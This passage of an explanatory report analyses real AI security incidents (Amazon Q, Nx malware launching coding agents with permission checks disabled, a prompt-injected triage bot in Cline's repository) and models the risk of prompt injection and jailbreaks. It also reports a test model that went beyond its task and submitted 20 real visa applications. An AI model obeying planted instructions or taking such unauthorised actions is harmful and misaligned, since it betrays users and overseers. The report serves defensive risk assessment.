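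An attacker got a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, which is available as an extension for a popular code editor, but the attack failed. In its security bulletin, Amazon attributed the breach to an access token in its build system and said a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had made the prompt defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Both said customers lost nothing, though neither is a neutral source. People had installed the extension more than 900,000 times, a figure that measures potential exposure rather than actual harm.

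For several hours on 26 and 27 August 2025, the official download of Nx, a tool that many JavaScript programmers use to build their software, contained malware. The malware collected access keys without the help of AI, but it also looked for coding assistants on the victim's computer, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started them with their permission checks switched off and a prompt to list files such as cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted what it found in public projects under the victim's GitHub account. The security company GitGuardian found more than 2,000 distinct secrets in those projects. The attackers later used stolen keys to make thousands of private projects public.

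The evidence for this is unusually good because outside researchers could read both the malware and the stolen data, and could see how little of the attack depended on AI. The malware took the most damaging items, the GitHub keys, with ordinary commands, and a conventional search program could have listed the wallets. With the assistants, the attackers didn't need to predict where each victim kept their files. As in the Binance theft, the attackers already controlled the computer when they turned to the AI tool, so resistance to planted web pages or emails would not have helped. A refusal by the assistant might have helped, but the malware would still have taken the keys.

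An attacker seems to have compromised the coding assistant Cline through an AI tool that its developers used. They had a Claude-based agent sort bug reports, which anyone could file on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction planted in a report's title could make this agent run commands. From there, an attacker could reach the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan reported this to the company on 1 January 2026, got no answer and published his findings on 9 February. The developers then quickly removed the agent, but left one publishing key valid by mistake. On 17 February, somebody used that key to release a version of Cline that also installed the personal agent OpenClaw.

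Cline's developers confirmed the unauthorised release. The link to prompt injection depends more on the account of Khan, who says that someone else found his test of the attack and used it against Cline. The harm was limited because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and not every download means that a person installed it. But whoever held the key could have released something much worse. A stranger's bug report would have been harmless without an agent to act on it. Guan's attack two months later also relied on coding agents that read public comments and had access to private keys.

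### What gets called an AI attack

The Binance theft also shows how quickly people can link an incident to AI. On 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported only an early suspicion that the attackers had used one engineer's laptop. That evening, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported commentator Eric Schiffer's prediction that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. There was little evidence at that point for any account of the method, and Binance released its findings four days later.

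*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026), published on 2 November, links AI to the Binance theft in its headline. The article cites security experts who believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That may well be true of the hackers in general, but it is not evidence that they used AI in the Binance theft.

On 3 November, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was making hacking "so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this as Zhao blaming AI for the breach, although the quoted words are about hacking in general. The site added that the news should benefit security companies. A company that has lost billions also has a reason to prefer this explanation, because a powerful new threat sounds less embarrassing than an engineer running a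 stranger's code on a work computer.

The infection of Engineer A's computer helped the attackers choose their next targets but did not cause the theft, which Landymore's headline blames on "vibe coding" (having AI write one's software). Engineer A wanted to install an AI coding tool in June when the malicious advertisement led to the tampered Homebrew. But anyone looking for Homebrew could have clicked that advertisement, and Binance replaced the infected computer.

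People can also mistake ordinary automation for AI. After the theft, the thieves or their launderers made about 40,000 transactions through roughly 12,000 cryptocurrency wallets, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said the laundering was "on autopilot", but he thought people were probably supervising an automated process and that no AI agent was involved.

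Databases of AI incidents can pick up these errors, especially if software sorts the news for them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such database. Its entry *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (May 2026), which has an AI-generated summary, covers Binance's use of AI to protect its customers. A count of entries that mention Binance and AI would include both this entry and the theft. Totals of money lost are even easier to distort. If a database marks each incident as either AI-related or not, its AI total includes either all $6.3 billion from the Binance theft or none of it, and that one decision could outweigh every other entry.

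### What goes unreported

Other attacks are never reported. Segal points out that victims of a fake job interview have a reason to keep quiet, because an employee who suspects that the coding test was malicious can report it only by admitting to using a company laptop to interview for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the same incentive exists at any company whose staff might look for another job.

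Victims also may not notice an attack. The Binance theft was impossible to miss because billions of dollars left the exchange on public ledgers, and the Nx attackers posted what they had stolen where anyone could see it. An agent that quietly forwards a few emails leaves much less evidence. Even in the Binance case, AI's role could have gone unrecorded. Binance first suspected a single laptop, and its investigators found the other points of entry later, despite the destroyed traces. A smaller company might have stopped after finding the infected laptop, and its report would not have mentioned an AI tool.

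The two biases do not cancel out, because exaggeration mostly affects large thefts already in the news, while underreporting mostly affects small or unnoticed ones. The public record may therefore overstate the share of known losses due to AI and still miss most hijackings of AI tools.

To get more employees to report these incidents, Segal suggests that companies announce in advance that they will not punish anyone who ran something they shouldn't have while job hunting and then reported it. He says almost no company has done so, and those that haven't should expect such reports to arrive late and incomplete.

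## Estimating practical risk from test results

Known incidents are too few, and people report them too unevenly, to show how often AI tools cause harm. An organisation that wants to know its own risk has to build an estimate from parts, one of which is the attack success rate. For indirect prompt injection, the expected harm over a year is

*N* × *c* × *s* × *L*.

Here *N* is the number of times an agent reads a planted instruction, *c* is the chance that the model obeys it, *s* is the chance that the application then permits the action and no safeguard stops it, and *L* is the average loss when the action goes through. The same calculation applies to jailbreaks if *N* is the number of attempts and *s* is the chance that the answer gets past the filters and somebody manages to use it.

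Each factor must be conditional on the earlier ones. *s* should be the share of actions that safeguards miss when the model has obeyed a planted instruction, which can be very different from the share they miss across all planted instructions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Crude instructions | Skilled instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by the agent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
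| Obeyed by the model | 9 (1%) | 50 (50%) | 59 (5.9%) |
| Share that safeguards miss | 5% | 80% | 12.5% of all 1,000 |
| Actions that go through | 0.45 | 40 | About 40 |

About 40 of the 59 obeyed instructions lead to a completed action, so *s* is 69%. A company that tested its safeguards separately on all 1,000 instructions would find they missed only 12.5%. Multiplying that by the 5.9% overall compliance rate would give about seven completed actions per 1,000 instructions, less than a fifth of the true number. The loss should likewise be averaged over only the attacks that got through, because skilled attackers probably choose more valuable targets.

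A company can avoid part of this problem by attacking its finished product with the safeguards running, which measures *c* × *s* directly. Reducing that result to account for the same safeguards would count their protection twice.

### An agent that browses the web

The search of Common Crawl by Khodayari and colleagues gives a starting point for *N*. They found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 0.8 per 100,000. If an agent reads 100,000 pages a year (about 270 a day) and obeys 0.6% of the planted instructions, as the closed models did in their summarising test, it will obey about 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. A company with 10,000 such agents should expect them to obey about 50 a year.

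Most of these would do little harm. In the full collection, only 170 of the 15,387 instructions, or 1.1%, were attempts to steal data or run commands. If models follow those at the same rate as the rest, the company's agents will follow one about every two years. If the safeguards let one in five of these actions through and each costs $10,000, the expected loss is about $1,100 a year for the company, or 11 cents per agent. The last two assumptions are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also excludes smaller harms, such as an agent recommending a product based on praise planted by its seller.

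Even the measured numbers may not suit a particular company. In the same study, the compliance rate was about 2.5% when pages were converted to plain text before the models read them. For a company whose agents do this, that rate would mean 200 obeyed instructions instead of 50. The test also gave every distinct wording equal weight, whereas a browsing agent would encounter common wordings more often. One template, which asks for random numbers, was on nearly a quarter of the affected pages, so how readily models obey it has a large effect on the number of obeyed instructions but almost none on the harm.

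Exposure is also uneven. The 9,676 pages were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched, so most agents would encounter no planted instructions, while an agent that worked on an affected site all day could read hundreds. Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates for job listings, web hosting and shopping, even among some popular sites, and lower rates for banking and air travel. A recruitment agency should therefore assume more exposure than an airline. The potential loss also varies. Instructions to steal data or run commands mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to customer records and internal systems.

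### An email aimed at one company

The web average is not useful when an attacker chooses the victim. An email assistant will read a stranger's message whenever its user asks for an inbox summary, so exposure is almost certain. Google also assumed exposure in its test of Gemini.

Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 employees, and 900 of their assistants read it. If the model follows the email's instructions 1% of the time and safeguards again let one in five actions through, about two employees lose data. The table compares this with the web example.

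| | 10,000 agents browsing for a year | One email to 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions read | About 8,000 (measured rate, assumed reading) | 900 (assumed) |
| Chance that the model obeys | 0.6% (measured) | 1% (assumed) |
| Obeyed instructions | About 50 | 9 |
| Obeyed instructions to steal data or run commands | About 0.5 | 9 |
| Actions that go through, at an assumed one in five | About 0.1 | About 2 |

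The browsing agents would take about 16 years to obey as many dangerous instructions as the assistants obey after one email. The compliance rates are similar, and nearly all of the difference comes from the content of the instructions. Few people who plant text on public web pages are trying to steal anything, but this attacker wrote the email to steal.

The assumed 1% could also be far too low. If it is the average over 100 candidate emails, of which only one works, an attacker could find that one by testing on their own account. This would raise *c* to nearly 100%, and about 900 assistants could obey instead of nine, although the model and its test score are the same.

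Losses from such an email are also correlated, because every employee uses the same assistant. The company would probably lose either almost nothing or a great deal, and an expected value of two thefts describes neither outcome well. A company deciding how much to spend on permission limits should also calculate what it would lose if all 900 assistants obeyed the email.

### The arithmetic of bans

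A jailbreaker, or an attacker who is testing emails on their own account, risks losing that account. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* the chance that the provider bans the account after a failure. The attacker succeeds on the first attempt with probability *p*. To succeed on the second, they must fail once, escape a ban and then succeed, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*p*. Adding up all the later attempts in the same way gives the chance of success before a ban:

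*p* / (*p* + *b* − *pb*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p*) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (*b*), both assumed values, an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before each account is banned. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed.

Bans give much less protection if accounts are cheap. If each account has a 17% chance of success, an attacker needs about six accounts on average, and ten accounts give an 84% chance of at least one success. The average number of attempts needed is still 100, the same as without bans. The bans only add the price of the accounts, about $120 if each costs $20. Raising the chance of a ban to 50% would cut the chance of success to 2% per account and raise the average cost to about $1,000. That might deter someone who is just curious, but it would hardly deter a criminal group that expected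 to steal more than that.

The formula assumes that the provider learns nothing and that each new account starts afresh. If the provider learned enough from each ban to halve *p* for the next account, the attacker's total chance of success would level off at about 31%, however many accounts they bought. Linking accounts would also help, because one ban could then close several. Alibaba moved quickly to new accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000, which shows how hard linking can be against a well-funded customer. Bans don't directly stop the email itself, because its sender needs no account with the provider once the testing is over.

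### Frameworks for companies and researchers

Published frameworks cover different parts of this calculation. The one Goh and colleagues developed at Singapore's GovTech deals mainly with how a finished chatbot responds. A company first lists the risks that matter for its product. An aerospace parts manufacturer, for example, may worry more about wrong technical details than about hateful language, while the maker of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. GovTech chose undesirable content, specialised advice and political content for its list, because people expect a government chatbot to be authoritative and politically neutral.

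The company then attacks the chatbot and calculates a safety score, which is the share of safe responses, or one minus the attack success rate. Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. A poor score does not necessarily make a product unfit for release either, because safeguards such as requiring users to log in can make attacks less likely. The researchers set no general pass mark and suggest using the first results as a baseline.

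The score covers simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from a specialist. It also depends on the mix of test prompts. If a tenth of the prompts ask for medical advice but half of the real users do, the overall score will give medical failures too little weight. Correcting this requires records of real conversations. Goh and colleagues note that these are often unavailable because of privacy rules and limited data.

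*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) covers more of the product. The framework grew out of work on an assistant for a clinical research platform. It sorts failures into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Each category has its own tests, which cover the guardrails, how the prompt is assembled, and the surrounding software. To test for leaks, for example, a company puts invented patient identifiers into the documents and checks whether they appear in answers where they don't belong.

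Two of Zhou's proposals would help fill in the risk chain. A company can keep a fixed set of important tests and rerun it whenever the model, the prompts or the documents change, so that it doesn't rely on an outdated value of *c*. It can also run the assistant alongside the existing process for a trial period, recording its answers without acting on them. That would show what users ask and which documents the assistant retrieves, and so how often it is exposed to material from outsiders. The trial would still miss attackers who only become interested after the launch.

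Zhou's framework is "risk-based" in the sense that the company tests the most consequential functions most thoroughly. It needs experts, who are often scarce, to write reference answers and judge borderline cases. It also depends on access to logs and control over the configuration, which a company may lack when it uses someone else's hosted model. Zhou sets no metrics or thresholds, and nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations, so there is no evidence on whether it reduces incidents.

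Lukošiūtė and Swanda address whether attackers will use a technique and how much damage they could do, which the two testing frameworks mostly leave out. Their four adoption factors (cost, scale, ease of use and evasion of defences) help estimate the number of attempts. Three further factors concern impact: how capable and harmful the likely attackers are, whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets less skilled people attack.

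Lukošiūtė and Swanda based their moderate rating of chat assistants' help with hacking on these factors. But their phishing example shows how uncertain such judgements are, because AI-written emails appeared to meet several of the adoption criteria, yet observed use by criminals was low. The factors are therefore better as a checklist than as a forecast, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that they probably missed some important ones.

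To turn the checklist into numbers, a company would need to know what real attackers do, how well they manage without AI, and what each method costs them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite one cost comparison, which the evaluator METR published in 2024. On tasks that both people and AI could do, the AI cost about a thirtieth as much as people. A difference that large could make some unprofitable attacks worthwhile, so *N* might rise even if the success rate stayed the same.

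| Framework | Part of the chain it helps with | What organisations rarely have |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | The response of the whole application | Records of real conversations and an agreed pass mark |
| Zhou | Responses, safeguards and changes over time | Enough experts, full logs and control over the hosted model |
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda | Number of attempts and size of the harm | Data on attackers' behaviour, costs and results without AI |

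A company could combine all three, but it would still have to guess how often anyone will attack it. Individual companies see too few attacks to estimate this well, which is one argument for collecting reports centrally.

### What incident reports could add

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to report critical safety incidents to state regulators. The laws are similar, and California's shows how much such reports could reveal.

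The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description, and states whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals.

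The threshold for a critical incident is very high. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Two other kinds, stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, count only if they result in death or injury. Only the fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

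Hardly any known attack on AI products would qualify. EchoLeak had no known victim, and the theft of passwords through Nx apparently cost far less than $1 billion. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but people seem to have directed it throughout. The duty to report also falls only on developers of frontier models, so a company whose agent is hijacked has no duty under this law unless it also trains such a model. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which rules out many jailbreak answers.

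The reports could still improve estimates of the rarest and worst outcomes, for which tests provide almost no evidence. Even a year without reports would provide a little evidence. If incidents occur independently and developers report every one, a year with none is reasonably compatible with a true average of up to three a year. A year without reports would provide no evidence about smaller thefts.

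The form also has no questions about how many people used the model, how many attacks failed or how much money was lost. Without the number of uses, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate, and a developer may look more dangerous simply because it has ten times as many customers. Outsiders can't easily get this missing information, because the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law.

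Members of the public can also submit incidents confidentially through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which could bring in cases that developers miss. But while the office must review developers' reports, it may choose whether to review the public's, and its yearly totals will cover only incidents it has reviewed.

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it also requires yearly independent audits, unlike the laws in California and New York. Auditors might see logs and near misses that never appear in an incident report. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI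 on the Hot Seat* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, said the state would publish anonymised totals from January 2028. A developer may have to report the same incident to all three states, so adding their totals could count it three times, and anonymised figures would make the duplicates hard to find.

Less serious incidents would be more useful for estimating frequencies because they happen more often. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Nobody had attacked the model, and the episode appears to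 fall well below California's threshold, but the model's unwanted action still got past whatever safeguards the test had.

The White House's AI task force has since said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. Reports of minor incidents and blocked attempts would help companies estimate *c* and *s* if developers also disclosed how many agent sessions they had examined to find them.
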